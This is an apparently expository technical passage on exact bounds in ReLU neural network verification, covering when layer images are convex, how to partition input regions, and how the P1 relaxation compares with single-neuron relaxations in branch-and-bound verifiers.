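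Whether an image is convex depends on the region as well as the network. Suppose that in the network for max(x₁, x₂) the second input ranges over [0, 2] instead of [0, 1]. The flattened segment then runs from (0, 0) to (0, 2) and extends beyond the triangle, so the hidden image is not convex. Cutting the region at x₂ = 1 gives two pieces with convex images. The lower piece is the unit square, whose image is the triangle, and the upper piece maps onto the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The neuron remains unstable on the lower piece because the cut does not follow the line x₁ = x₂, where the neuron changes sign.

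### Whether the condition is necessary

Mao and colleagues write that their conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. This holds for what the first layers of a network can guarantee regardless of which layers follow, but not for every individual network.

To see the sense in which it is true, suppose that the image S of a piece at some layer is not convex. Then there is a point z* that lies in the hull of S but not in S. Let the rest of the network compute

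g(z) = |z₁ − z₁*| + … + |z_n − z_n*|,

which takes one more ReLU layer and a sum. S is closed, because it is a finite union of polytopes, so g has a positive minimum on S. But g(z*) = 0, and P1's lower bound is at most the minimum of g over the hull, so the bound is too low. Every nonconvex image therefore has some continuation for which P1 fails.

P1 may still return exact bounds when different layers follow the L-shaped image. For example, if those layers compute ρ(p) + ρ(q), P1 returns the exact range, [0, 1], even though the condition fails. The network passes p and q separately to its second ReLU layer, so the image there is still an L.

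This can happen in at least two other ways. The neurons of the next ReLU layer may all be inactive on the hull, so they output 0 everywhere and the shape of the image no longer matters. Or a piece may have loose bounds that lie within the range set by other pieces. For example, if one piece has outputs in [1, 2] and P1 returns [0.5, 2.5] for it, the error does not affect the combined bounds when another piece's outputs fill [0, 3].

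The condition can therefore require more pieces than a given network needs, but we can use it to tell when the bounds are exact. P1 returns an interval with no indication of whether any input attains its ends. If the images are convex, some input is certain to attain each end, and we can check convexity without already knowing the answer. Without convexity, we would need other evidence, such as an input whose output equals the bound.

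### Changing the network instead of cutting the region

Mao and colleagues describe a second way to get exact bounds, which adds neurons to the network instead of splitting the region. Copying the input into every hidden layer is not enough for later constraints to rule out false points. In the two-input network, the false point u = (1, 1) was the average of two genuine runs. If every layer also carries a copy of x, the hull contains the average of the two copies too, so it still allows u = (1, 1), now together with x = (−1, 0).

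The construction that does work is the clipping mentioned in the previous section. Suppose the exact range of an output y on X is [l, u]. Two further ReLUs compute

y′ = l + ρ(y − l),

y″ = u − ρ(u − y′).

If y lies in [l, u], both steps return it unchanged, so the new network computes the same function on X. But the relaxation may allow values of y outside the range. Since ρ is never negative, the first step ensures y′ ≥ l and the second ensures y″ ≤ u. Because y′ ≥ l, ρ(u − y′) is at most u − l, so y″ ≥ l. The relaxed output therefore stays within [l, u], however loose the relaxation of the earlier layers is. For the two-input network, where P1 returned [0, 2] instead of [1, 2], appending the single step 1 + ρ(f − 1) is enough.

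This works only because 1 is the true minimum. If we had guessed 1.5, the new network would have bounds of [1.5, 2], but it would compute a different function, and the bounds would be false for the original. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is impractical for this reason, and use it only to show that a network with exact bounds exists for every continuous piecewise-linear function.

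They contrast this with the result of Baader and colleagues that no ReLU network that computes the maximum has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation. But Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box inside the domain, while the clipped network needs them only on one region chosen in advance. By that weaker standard, clipping also works for single-neuron relaxations, and even for interval arithmetic. For example, on the unit square, interval arithmetic bounds c + d by [0, 2], and clipping the output at 1 reduces this to the exact range [0, 1].

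On a smaller box, the triangle relaxation is not exact for the clipped network. If both inputs range over [0.4, 0.6], the maximum is at most 0.6, but the relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.7, which clipping at 1 does not change. P1 meets the stricter standard for the maximum of two numbers without clipping, because x₂ + ρ(x₁ − x₂) needs only one ReLU layer and P1 is exact on such networks for every box. The maximum function, unlike the clipping construction, therefore separates P1 from single-neuron relaxations.

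## Building the partition and checking that images are convex

The theorem on several pieces assumes that suitable pieces are already available. Mao and colleagues outline a procedure for finding them, Algorithm 1, but leave a practical version to future work.

### Algorithm 1

The algorithm works through the network one layer at a time and keeps a list of pairs (H, S). H is a convex piece of the input region, and S is its exact image at the current layer.

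1. Start with the single pair (X, X), where X is the whole input region.
2. For each pair, compute g(S), where g is the function of the next layer.
3. If g(S) is a convex polytope, replace the pair with (H, g(S)).
4. Otherwise, divide H into convex polytopes whose images after g are all convex, using as few as possible. Replace the pair with one pair for each part.
5. After the last layer, run P1 on every H in the list. Return the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound.

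Affine layers always pass the test in step 3, so only ReLU layers can add pieces. In the network for the maximum of d numbers in [0, 1], every image is convex, so the algorithm never divides anything.

As written, the algorithm tests whether each image is convex straight after the ReLU layer, but the theorem only requires convexity after the next affine map. We can relax the test by treating ρ and the affine map after it as a single step g, which sometimes reduces the number of pieces needed.

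Step 5 repeats work if the algorithm has already computed every image exactly. The final S is then the set of outputs from H, so its smallest and largest coordinates are the exact bounds. P1 is more useful when we know the images are convex without computing them, for example from the structure of the network.

Mao and colleagues say that dividing a nonconvex image into convex parts and merging redundant parts might both take a lot of computation. Their pseudocode has no line for the merging, and they give no method for the convexity test in step 3. Finding the fewest convex parts is already hard for a single fixed shape. Chazelle (1983), in *A Decision Procedure for Optimal Polyhedron Partitioning*, considers the problem of finding the smallest set of non-overlapping convex polyhedra that make up a given polyhedron. Step 4 also requires the inputs that map to each part to form a convex polytope.

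### Splitting the two-input example

In the two-input network, for which P1 returned [0, 2] instead of [1, 2], the image of the first ReLU layer is a triangle with two protruding segments. Dividing the input square into three pieces is enough to make the bounds exact.

Suppose we cut the square along the line v₂ = 0, which runs from (−1, −⅓) to (1, 1). Below this line u₂ is 0 and u₁ takes every value from 0 to 2, so the hidden image is a segment. P1 returns the exact range [1, 2] there, even though v₁ still changes sign.

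Above the line, the hidden image is the triangle plus a segment that sticks out from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The convex hull of this image has corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The hull contains the unreachable point (½, 1), where f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| is ½. P1 returns [0.5, 2] on this side. The cut therefore raises the overall lower bound from 0 to 0.5, which is enough to prove the requirement f ≥ 0.5 that P1 could not prove on the whole square.

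A second cut, at v₁ = 0 and only through the upper part, separates the triangle from the segment.

| Piece | Corners in the input square | Hidden image |
|---|---|---|
| v₂ ≤ 0 | (−1, −1), (1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, −⅓) | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| v₂ ≥ 0, v₁ ≤ 0 | (−1, ⅓), (−½, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
| v₂ ≥ 0, v₁ ≥ 0 | (−1, −⅓), (−½, 0), (−1, ⅓) | triangle (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) |

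P1 returns [1, 2] on each piece, so the combined bounds are exact. Any cover of the square by pieces with convex images needs at least three pieces. A convex part of the image that contains (2, 0) must lie on the horizontal axis, because a segment from (2, 0) to any point off the axis immediately leaves the image. Likewise, a convex part that contains (0, 2) must lie on the vertical axis, so the inside of the triangle needs a third piece. The next affine map is one-to-one, so it cannot make a nonconvex image convex.

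These three pieces pass the relaxed test but not the strict one. The second ReLU layer bends the image of each segment at its midpoint, where u₁ or u₂ equals 1, and only the last affine map makes the image convex again. To get convex images right after every ReLU layer, we have to cut both segments in half, which gives five pieces. To make every neuron stable, we also have to separate the inputs for which v₁ and v₂ are both negative, which gives six. Each of the six has its own sign pattern, so no partition into stable pieces can be smaller.

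The count of five depends on where we made the first cuts. If we cut at v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1 instead, we remove two triangular corners from the left side of the square. The corner with v₁ ≥ 1 maps to the segment from (1, 0) to (2, 0), and the corner with v₂ ≥ 1 maps to the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The remaining piece maps to the triangle alone, because its flattened parts now end where the triangle does. Every neuron in the second ReLU layer is stable on each piece, so these three pieces pass even the strict test.

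Step 4 allows either choice, since both produce three pieces at the first ReLU layer. At the next ReLU layer, one choice leads to five pieces, while the other still has three. Minimizing the number of pieces at each layer therefore does not guarantee the fewest overall.

### Convexity straight after a ReLU layer

The strict test has a geometric meaning. Let S be a convex polytope of values just before a ReLU layer. Neurons that are never positive on S always output 0. The active cell is the part of S where all the other neurons are nonnegative. Then ρ(S) is convex exactly when ρ maps the active cell onto all of ρ(S).

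If the active cell produces the whole image, the image is convex because ρ is linear on that cell. Conversely, suppose ρ(S) is convex. Each neuron that is positive somewhere on S has a positive output at some point of ρ(S), and averaging one such point per neuron gives a point y in ρ(S) where all these outputs are positive. Take any point z in ρ(S) and move slightly from z towards y. The new point is in ρ(S) by convexity, and all these outputs are positive there, so only the active cell can produce it. The new point approaches z as the step shrinks to zero. Since the active cell is closed and bounded, its image is closed and therefore contains z.

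When an image passes the strict test, the inputs outside the active cell are redundant, because every hidden value they produce also comes from an input in the active cell, and later layers depend only on hidden values. For max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square, we can keep only the half with x₁ ≥ x₂, where the network returns x₁. If a piece passes the strict test at every ReLU layer, repeating this at each layer leaves a smaller piece with the same outputs, on which the whole network is affine.

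The two-input example fits this pattern. Of its six stable pieces, the one with v₁ and v₂ both negative has hidden image (0, 0), which lies in the triangle. Two others have the inner halves of the two segments as their images, and these also lie in the triangle. Dropping these three redundant pieces leaves three, as many as the cuts at v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1 produce. The strict test therefore saves no more pieces than splitting at every sign change and discarding the redundant ones. To save more by leaving neurons unstable, we need images that become convex only after the next affine map.

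We can check the strict condition without listing all the sign patterns. If every neuron is positive somewhere on S, the condition is that ρ(S) lies inside S. For each inequality a·y ≤ b that defines S, we must show that a·ρ(x) ≤ b for every x in S. This is a verification problem with a single ReLU layer, and it may still be hard if many neurons are unstable. If only one neuron is unstable, one linear program per inequality is enough, because ρ is linear on the side where that neuron is negative.

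### Unions of two polytopes

After the next affine map, the image may be convex even though no single cell covers it, as happened when (p, q) ↦ p − q mapped the L-shaped image onto an interval. To recognize such cases, a program has to decide whether a union of polytopes is convex.

For two polytopes this is straightforward. Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella (2009), in *Exact Join Detection for Convex Polyhedra and Other Numerical Abstractions*, prove that the union of A and B fails to be convex exactly when A has an inequality and a corner such that

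- the corner lies on the boundary of the inequality,
- some point of B violates the inequality, and
- B does not contain the corner.

This leaves a gap because the line segment from the corner to the point of B that violates the inequality exits A immediately. B is closed and does not contain the corner, so the segment enters B only after some distance, and the points in between belong to neither polytope.

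Under (p, q) ↦ p − q, the two arms of the L become A = [0, 1] and B = [−1, 0]. The only inequality of A that B violates is t ≥ 0. A's only corner on the boundary t = 0 is 0, which B also contains, so the union is convex. Under (p, q) ↦ (p + q, p − q), A runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and B from (0, 0) to (1, −1). Points (s, t) of A satisfy s ≤ t, which B violates. A's corner (1, 1) lies on the boundary s = t but not in B, so the test correctly rejects the union, which is the V from the previous section.

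If A and B lie in n dimensions and have l₁ and l₂ inequalities and m₁ and m₂ corners, the worst-case cost is of the order of

n(l₁m₁ + l₁m₂ + l₂m₁).

The three terms come from comparing A's inequalities with its own corners, A's inequalities with B's corners, and B's inequalities with A's corners. An earlier algorithm's bound, n(l₁ + l₂)m₁m₂, is larger because it multiplies the number of A's corners by the number of B's.

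The formula can give a very large number of operations because shapes can have many corners. A ten-dimensional box has 20 inequalities and 1,024 corners, so comparing two such boxes takes about 600,000 operations. In 30 dimensions, it takes about six trillion. Bagnara and colleagues also provide a much faster test for boxes, but images inside a network are rarely boxes.

The test also needs both the inequalities and the corners, and converting one description into the other takes exponential time in the worst case. A program that has only one of them can instead use an algorithm from *Convexity Recognition of the Union of Polyhedra* (Torrisi, Bemporad and Fukuda, 2003), which presents separate methods for polytopes given by inequalities, by corners or by both. For two polytopes, all of these methods take polynomial time.

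### Unions of many polytopes

A layer with several unstable neurons can produce many polytopes, and testing them in pairs can fail in two ways.

Merging pieces in pairs can miss a larger convex union. For example, a 3 × 3 square can be divided into a central unit square and four 1 × 2 rectangles arranged around it like a pinwheel. No two of these five pieces form a convex union, so a program that only merges pairs keeps all five, even though together they form the square.

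Checking segments between pairs of corners can also accept a union that is not convex. The union of two polytopes is convex if and only if it contains every segment from a corner of one to a corner of the other, but this does not extend to three or more polytopes. For example, the union of the three sides of a triangle contains every segment between their corners but not the inside of the triangle.

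*A case when the union of polytopes is convex* (Bárány and Fukuda, 2004) gives the correct condition for any number of polytopes in d dimensions. The union is convex if and only if it contains the convex hull of every set of at most d + 1 corners with at most one from each polytope. In the triangle example, choosing a different corner from each side gives the full triangle, which the union does not contain, so the condition correctly fails. But the number of such sets grows quickly with the dimension, and it is difficult to check whether several polytopes together cover a given hull.

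There is probably no efficient general test for whether a union of polytopes is convex. Elbassioni and Tiwary (2010), in *On a Cone Covering Problem*, prove that the problem is coNP-complete when the dimension and the number of polytopes can both vary, whether the polytopes are given by their inequalities or by their corners. They leave open whether it is as hard when both descriptions are given. Their result concerns arbitrary collections of polytopes, whereas those in a network all come from one convex set, so it does not settle how hard the test is for ReLU images.

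Given the right pair of points, we can easily refute convexity by following the segment between them from one polytope to the next and finding a gap. Directly after a ReLU layer, we can check a single point instead. A point y is in ρ(S) if S contains some x that equals y wherever y is positive and is at most 0 elsewhere, which one linear program can check. In the two-input network, u = (1, 1) is reachable only if v = (1, 1), but every point in the tilted rectangle satisfies v₁ + v₂ ≤ 1. A verifier can therefore try a few averages of reachable points before it attempts a full test.

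### Merging pieces

One way to carry out step 4 is to cut the piece at every sign change of the new layer and then merge parts. Merged parts must form a convex set in the input region, and their images must also form a convex set. In the two-input example, the part where v₁ and v₂ are both positive and the part where both are negative have images whose union is convex, because the triangle contains (0, 0). But the parts themselves touch only at (−½, 0) in the input square, so their union there is not convex and they cannot be merged.

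If the earlier layers are affine on the original piece, two parts that differ in the sign of just one neuron form a polytope in the input space when merged, because merging only removes the inequality for that neuron. In the example, this lets us merge the two parts with v₂ ≤ 0, which reduces four parts to three.

Bagnara and colleagues distinguish a pairwise merged collection, in which no two members have a convex union, from a fully merged one, in which no group of two or more does. Testing every such group among m polytopes could take 2ᵐ − m − 1 tests, which is more than a million for m = 20. Bagnara and colleagues report preliminary evidence that merging pairs removes most of the redundancy in some applications, but those applications were in hardware and software analysis, not neural networks.

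Dropping a piece whose image lies inside another piece's image is simpler than merging the two. If we know the corners of the first image and the inequalities that define the second, we can confirm that the first lies inside the second by checking that every corner satisfies every inequality. The theorem allows us to drop the piece because the remaining pieces still produce all the outputs.

Merging parts saves work at later layers, where each part removed might have split again. The program must still list the sign patterns at the layer where it merges, because it has to construct the parts before it can merge them.

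### Cuts in deeper layers

Step 4 divides the input piece and its image together, which becomes harder after the first ReLU layer. Suppose a network computes m = max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square, and a later neuron changes sign at m = ½. The image is the interval [0, 1], which is easy to cut at ½. In the input region, m ≤ ½ on the square [0, ½]² and m ≥ ½ on the rest of the unit square, which is L-shaped.

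P1 needs a convex input region, so we cannot apply it directly to the L. Replacing the L with its convex hull would add inputs such as (¼, ¼), where m is only ¼. The bounds would still be sound but might no longer be exact. If we divide the L into two convex parts, the single cut produces three pieces instead of two.

If all the earlier neurons are stable on a piece, the input to a later neuron is an affine function of x there, so its sign changes across a flat cut. If an earlier neuron is unstable, the later neuron's boundary can bend where the earlier one changes sign. In the two-input network, the cut at u₁ = 1 is still the flat line v₁ = 1, because ρ(v₁) exceeds 1 exactly when v₁ does, but a program cannot assume that a boundary will stay flat.

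In the max example, we can avoid the problem by first discarding the redundant half of the square, where x₁ < x₂. On the other half m = x₁, so the cut at m = ½ is flat and gives two convex pieces. This works whenever the image was already convex right after the ReLU layer. If it became convex only after the next affine map, every cell may be needed. The program then has to store the cells inside each merged piece, cut each cell separately and try to merge the results again. When Mao and colleagues use P1 within branch and bound, their stopping rule requires both the input region and its images to be convex polytopes.

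### Exact reachability without a convexity test

Exact reachability methods compute the full set of outputs as a union of polytopes. They split at every sign change, so the network is affine on each piece and each image is a convex polytope. They therefore don't need to test unions for convexity, and every later cut is flat in the input region.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, build the partition one layer at a time. For a layer with n neurons, they intersect each incoming polytope with each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns and set the negative coordinates to 0. They then check whether the union of output polytopes overlaps the unsafe region. Because the union is exact, any overlap means that some input causes a violation, and no overlap proves that the network is safe.

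Another approach represents each polytope as a star set, which consists of a centre, direction vectors and linear inequalities on the vectors' coefficients. If the coefficients are the original inputs, the inequalities describe the input piece, and the centre and vectors describe the affine map to its image. A single star set then holds the same information as a pair (H, S) in Algorithm 1, plus the map between H and S.

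Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the face lattice, which records which faces of a polytope contain which others, from corners and edges up to the polytope itself. To process a neuron, they check the sign of the neuron's input at each corner. If both signs occur, they find the edges that cross the boundary where the input is 0, use the lattice to find every larger face that crosses it, and build one lattice for each side. They then set the neuron's coordinate to 0 at every corner of the negative side.

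This avoids the linear programs that other exact methods use to check whether a neuron changes sign. An affine map changes only the positions of the corners, so the lattice stays the same. Yang and colleagues can also trace a set of outputs back to the inputs that produced it, which the bounds from P1 do not allow.

Because the lattice records which corners lie on which faces, it also provides much of the information needed for the union test for two polytopes. But it can become very large. A box in n dimensions has 3ⁿ faces, which is about 59,000 for n = 10 and 3.5 billion for n = 20. Yang and colleagues tested the exact method on pixel-level changes to images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. In such tests, the size of the lattice limits how many pixels can vary at once.

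A faster version, used for the larger network VGG16, splits only at selected neurons and computes a subset of the reachable outputs. Any violation it finds is real, but it may miss some, so it cannot certify that a network is safe.

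## How the method compares with branch-and-bound verification

Complete verifiers in practical use already divide the problem into parts by branch and bound, but they usually split where neurons change sign, without checking whether each part's image is convex. Mao and colleagues compare two versions of branch and bound by counting the parts each can end with. One version bounds each part with a single-neuron relaxation, and the other uses P1.

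### The procedure

For a ReLU network f and an input polytope X, their version of branch and bound works as follows:

1. Start with one open subproblem, which is to bound f on X.
2. Choose an open subproblem and compute its bounds with the chosen relaxation.
3. If the bounds are certain to be exact, close the subproblem.
4. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron with input z and replace the subproblem with two new ones, one with the added constraint z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0.
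5. When no subproblem is open, return the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound for each output.

A split helps because the chosen neuron is stable in both new subproblems, so it needs no relaxation in either. The added constraint can also narrow the ranges of other neurons and make some of them stable.

The procedure always ends, because each split makes at least one more neuron stable, and a stable neuron stays stable on every smaller region. If U neurons are unstable at the start, the procedure closes at most 2ᵁ subproblems.

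The subproblems form a binary tree with the original problem at the root and the closed subproblems as leaves. The number of leaves can depend on the order in which the procedure chooses neurons. Mao and colleagues define partition complexity as the largest number of leaves over all allowed orders. Two leaves count separately even if their input regions overlap.

Overlaps occur when a neuron's input is 0 on part of the region. For example, suppose x ranges over [−2, 2], the first ReLU layer computes a = ρ(x − 1) and b = ρ(−x − 1), and a second-layer neuron has input z = a − b. Since z is 0 on [−1, 1], a split on z puts this interval on both sides. If we split on z first and continue until every neuron is stable, we get four leaves, two of which are the same interval [−1, 1]. If we split on the first-layer neurons first, we get three leaves.

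### Two rules for closing a subproblem

Step 3 requires a guarantee that the bounds are exact. A relaxation alone does not provide one, so Mao and colleagues give each version its own stopping rule.

With a single-neuron relaxation, a subproblem closes only when every neuron is stable on its region. The network is then affine there, so the relaxation is exact.

With P1, a subproblem closes once its input region and all its layer images are convex polytopes. This always holds when every neuron is stable, but it can also hold while some neurons are unstable. For example, the network for max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square has an unstable neuron, but its layer images are convex, so the P1 version closes the problem without splitting.

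Under both rules, splitting can continue after the bounds are exact. For example, P1 is exact on every network with one ReLU layer, but its stopping rule still requires a split if that layer's image is not convex.

### Why P1 never has the larger partition complexity

Mao and colleagues show that, for every ReLU network and every nonempty input polytope, the partition complexity with P1 is at most that with a single-neuron relaxation. They prove this by converting any P1 tree into a single-neuron tree with at least as many leaves.

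The first step is to show that P1's rule applies whenever all neurons are stable. If all neurons are stable on a subproblem, each neuron's input has a fixed sign there, so we can add the corresponding inequality for every neuron without excluding any x. Every neuron's input is then an affine function of x, and all the constraints become linear inequalities in x, so the input region is a convex polytope. Every layer's value is also an affine function of x on this region, so all the images are convex polytopes too.

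Now take any tree T that the P1 version can produce.

1. Every subproblem that T splits has an unstable neuron, since otherwise P1's rule would have closed it. The single-neuron version would not close it either, so it can make the same split. It can therefore reproduce the whole of T.
2. Some leaves of T may still have unstable neurons. The single-neuron version continues to split these until every neuron is stable. Each leaf of T becomes one or more leaves, so the new tree has at least as many leaves as T.
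3. The new tree is one that the single-neuron version can produce, so its number of leaves is at most the single-neuron partition complexity. The same bound then holds for T.

Since T could be any P1 tree, the bound also holds for the largest one, which proves the proposition.

Any single-neuron tree becomes a valid P1 tree, with no more leaves than before, if we remove everything below the first subproblem on each path that P1's rule would close. The smallest P1 tree is therefore never larger than the smallest single-neuron tree, so P1 is also at least as good when both versions use their best order.

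### When the two counts are equal

Mao and colleagues describe the partition complexity with P1 as "strictly lower" in their introduction and discussion, but they prove only "at most" in the proposition. They also note that the two counts are equal, both 1, when a network has no unstable neurons.

The counts can also be equal when some neurons are unstable. For example, the network that returns the pair (ρ(x), ρ(−x)) for x in [−1, 1] has the L-shaped image from the first section, so P1's rule does not close the root. A split on either neuron cuts the interval at 0 and makes both neurons stable on each half, so both versions end with two leaves.

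The two-input network, for which P1 returned [0, 2] instead of [1, 2], shows that a worst-case count can hide an advantage. The single-neuron version has to separate the six stable pieces found in the previous section, so it ends with six leaves regardless of the order in which it splits.

The P1 version can end with three if it first splits on the second-layer neurons with inputs u₁ − 1 and u₂ − 1, which makes the cuts at v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1 from the previous section.

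A poor splitting order loses this advantage. Suppose the P1 version first splits on v₂. On the side where v₂ ≤ 0, the first hidden image is a segment, but the second ReLU layer bends it at u₁ = 1, so the subproblem stays open. If the next split is on v₁, it separates the inputs with u₁ = 0 but leaves the bend in the other part, which needs another split, so this side ends with three leaves. On the side where v₂ ≥ 0, a split on v₁ separates the triangle from a vertical segment, which again has to be cut at its bend. This side also ends with three leaves, for a total of six, as many as with the single-neuron relaxation.

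| Stopping rule | Fewest leaves | Most leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron stable | 6 | 6 |
| P1, images convex after every layer | 3 | 6 |
| P1, images convex after the next affine map | 3 | 4 |

The last row uses the weaker condition that the theorem on several pieces allows. Under this condition, a bend in the final ReLU layer does not matter.

The right-hand column gives the partition complexity, as Mao and colleagues define it. Both versions have a partition complexity of six on this network, even though a good order halves the number of subproblems for P1 and doesn't change it for the single-neuron version.

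### The exponential gap for the maximum

The gap can be very large on some networks. Mao and colleagues give the example of a network that computes max(x₁, …, x_d) on [0, 1]ᵈ by comparing the numbers one at a time. The network has d − 1 unstable neurons. The i-th has input mᵢ − xᵢ₊₁, where mᵢ is the maximum of the first i numbers, so its input is negative when xᵢ₊₁ is a new maximum.

Every combination of signs is possible, because we can choose the numbers in order and place each one above or below the largest so far. Fixing the signs of some neurons therefore never determines the sign of another, and the single-neuron version has to split on all d − 1 neurons along every path. It ends with 2ᵈ⁻¹ leaves, or 512 for d = 10, whatever order it splits on them.

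The P1 version ends with one leaf because every image in this network is convex. The number of constraints P1 adds grows only linearly with d here, so Mao and colleagues conclude that the exponential gap also applies to running time.

Relaxing the strict single-neuron rule may change the figure of 512, depending on the order of the splits. The relaxed rule would let the single-neuron version close a subproblem whenever its bounds happen to be exact, for instance because it finds inputs that attain them.

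If branch-and-bound splits on the first neuron first, then m₂ equals x₁ on one side and x₂ on the other. Each side is again a maximum problem, now with d − 1 numbers. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of at least 1.5 for the maximum of two or more numbers, but the true maximum is 1. So no subproblem can close until all the neurons are stable, and there are still 2ᵈ⁻¹ leaves. Mao and colleagues use this order in their argument.

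Branch-and-bound can instead split on the last neuron first. On the side where x_d is the maximum, the output is x_d, and the relaxation returns the exact range [0, 1] even though all the earlier neurons are still unstable. On the other side, the output is m_{d−1}, and the same step applies to the previous neuron. Each split closes one side, so the procedure ends with only d leaves.

For d = 10, the more generous rule therefore leaves a gap of 512 to 1 with the worst order and 10 to 1 with the best. Practical verifiers choose the order with heuristics, which usually avoid the worst case but do not guarantee the best. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) trained a policy to choose splits in the verifier Marabou. The policy reduced average verification time on collision-avoidance networks by 6% to 56% compared with built-in heuristics.

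### Exact bounds and yes-or-no questions

Mao and colleagues compare procedures that compute exact bounds. Most verifiers instead check a yes-or-no property, such as whether a margin is positive everywhere in a region. They can close a subproblem once its bound is enough to decide the property, even if the bound is loose.

How much this saves depends on the threshold. In the maximum network, suppose the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of U on the maximum m of the numbers so far. The next step computes max(m, x) = x + ρ(m − x). The neuron's input ranges over [−1, U], so the triangle allows an output of up to U(m − x + 1)/(U + 1). After we add x, the result is largest at m = U and x = 1, where it equals

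U + 1/(U + 1).

The true maximum is 1 in every case, but the bound grows from 1 for a single number to 1.5 for two, 1.9 for three, 2.24 for four and about 3.79 for ten.

Suppose we want to prove that the maximum of ten numbers is at most 4. The first bound is 3.79, so no split is necessary. To prove that the maximum is at most 3, we have to split until at most six numbers remain, because the bound is 2.83 for six and 3.10 for seven. This takes four levels of splits. The table gives the number of leaves for several thresholds.

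| Property to prove | Leaves, first neuron first | Leaves, last neuron first |
|---|---|---|
| maximum ≤ 4 | 1 | 1 |
| maximum ≤ 3 | 16 | 5 |
| maximum ≤ 2 | 128 | 8 |
| maximum ≤ 1.2 | 512 | 10 |

P1's bound is exactly 1, so it proves all four properties without splitting. On the same network, its advantage over the triangle relaxation therefore ranges from none to a factor of 512, depending on the threshold and the order. The advantage is largest when the threshold is close to the true maximum.

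For yes-or-no questions, P1 still needs at most as many splits as the single-neuron version if the property is true and P1's bounds on each subproblem are at least as tight. Whenever P1 leaves a subproblem undecided, the single-neuron relaxation does too, so the single-neuron version can make the same splits and may need more. The rest of the proof is the same.

### How working verifiers close subproblems

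Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the usual procedure. The verifier computes a lower bound on a quantity that must be positive, such as the smallest margin. It closes the subproblem if the bound is positive and splits on another ReLU if the bound is negative. It reports that the property is false only when the signs of all the neurons are fixed and the bound is still negative.

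The bound usually becomes positive at some point along each path through the tree. Ren and colleagues speed up verification by searching for the first such point instead of bounding every subproblem along the way. They recorded trees from α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2025, on five image classifiers, and report tree sizes from 163 to 2,535. A complete tree over 12 neurons has 4,096 leaves, so most paths must have ended long before every neuron was stable.

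The single-neuron rule in the proposition would have to separate every sign pattern that occurs, which would make it infeasible for large networks. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) mentions a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. Even 800 neurons allow up to 2⁸⁰⁰ sign patterns, more than 10²⁴⁰.

In practice, verifiers can also stop without resolving every subproblem. The algorithm used in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) searches for a counterexample before it bounds each subproblem, and stops if it finds one. If time runs out first, it returns no verdict, so such a tool is complete only in principle, even for yes-or-no questions.

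Exact bounds have an advantage over a single verdict because they settle every threshold at once. If branch-and-bound closes a subproblem by showing that its outputs are at most 2, that also settles a threshold of 3, but the subproblem may have to be reopened for a threshold of 1.5. The verifier in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) records combinations of neuron signs that it has ruled out. It reuses them when a later question has a smaller input region or a smaller set of forbidden outputs, as when the threshold rises from 2 to 3. This made answering a series of related questions up to 1.9 times faster.

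Tighter bounds also reduce the number of subproblems in practice. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues used constraints from earlier steps to tighten the bounds inside α,β-CROWN. On a benchmark of collision-avoidance networks, this cut the number of subproblems from 7.2 million to 1.5 million. The result supports the idea that tighter bounds close subproblems sooner, but it does not test the proposition, because their verifier splits the input box rather than the neurons on this benchmark.

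Mao and colleagues suggest that multi-neuron relaxations could have a similar effect. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) already combined such relaxations with branch-and-bound, although Mao and colleagues, who cite it, write that all existing branch-and-bound methods bound their subproblems with single-neuron relaxations. More recently, Shmuel and Katz used heuristics designed for choosing splits to choose which neurons to constrain jointly.

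Branch and bound can generate joint constraints itself. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the verifier fixes two neurons as inactive and the subproblem closes. Any input that violates the property must then activate at least one of them. If s₁ and s₃ are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, this is the linear constraint s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1, which the verifier can add to every other subproblem. These constraints are much weaker than P1, and the verifier still closes subproblems by the sign of a bound, without checking whether any image is convex.

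## Where to cut: boxes, neuron boundaries and partial partitions

Branch and bound can split a problem either where a neuron changes sign or along an input axis, for example into inputs with x₁ ≤ ½ and x₁ ≥ ½. Axis cuts turn a box into smaller boxes, which are easy to store and to bound, but they may miss the places where the network bends. A neuron cut follows one of those bends exactly but may do little to reduce the error from other neurons. The better choice depends on the relaxation, the number of inputs and how many neurons contribute to the error.

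### Boxes and the maximum of two numbers

On the unit square, P1 bounds the network max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ρ(x₁ − x₂) exactly without any cut, but the triangle relaxation returns an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Suppose we cut the square into boxes of side h. In the box at the top right corner, [1 − h, 1]², the neuron's input ranges over [−h, h], so the triangle allows outputs up to (x₁ − x₂ + h)/2. Adding x₂ gives

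f ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + h)/2,

which is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 1 + h/2. The bound is 1.5 for h = 1, 1.25 for h = ½ and 1.125 for h = ¼.

The other boxes do not raise this bound, because the neuron is stable in boxes that the diagonal x₁ = x₂ does not cross, and boxes further down the diagonal have smaller outputs. A verifier therefore only has to keep cutting the corner box into four. The bound is 1.25 with four boxes and 1.125 with seven, and getting it below 1.01 takes 19.

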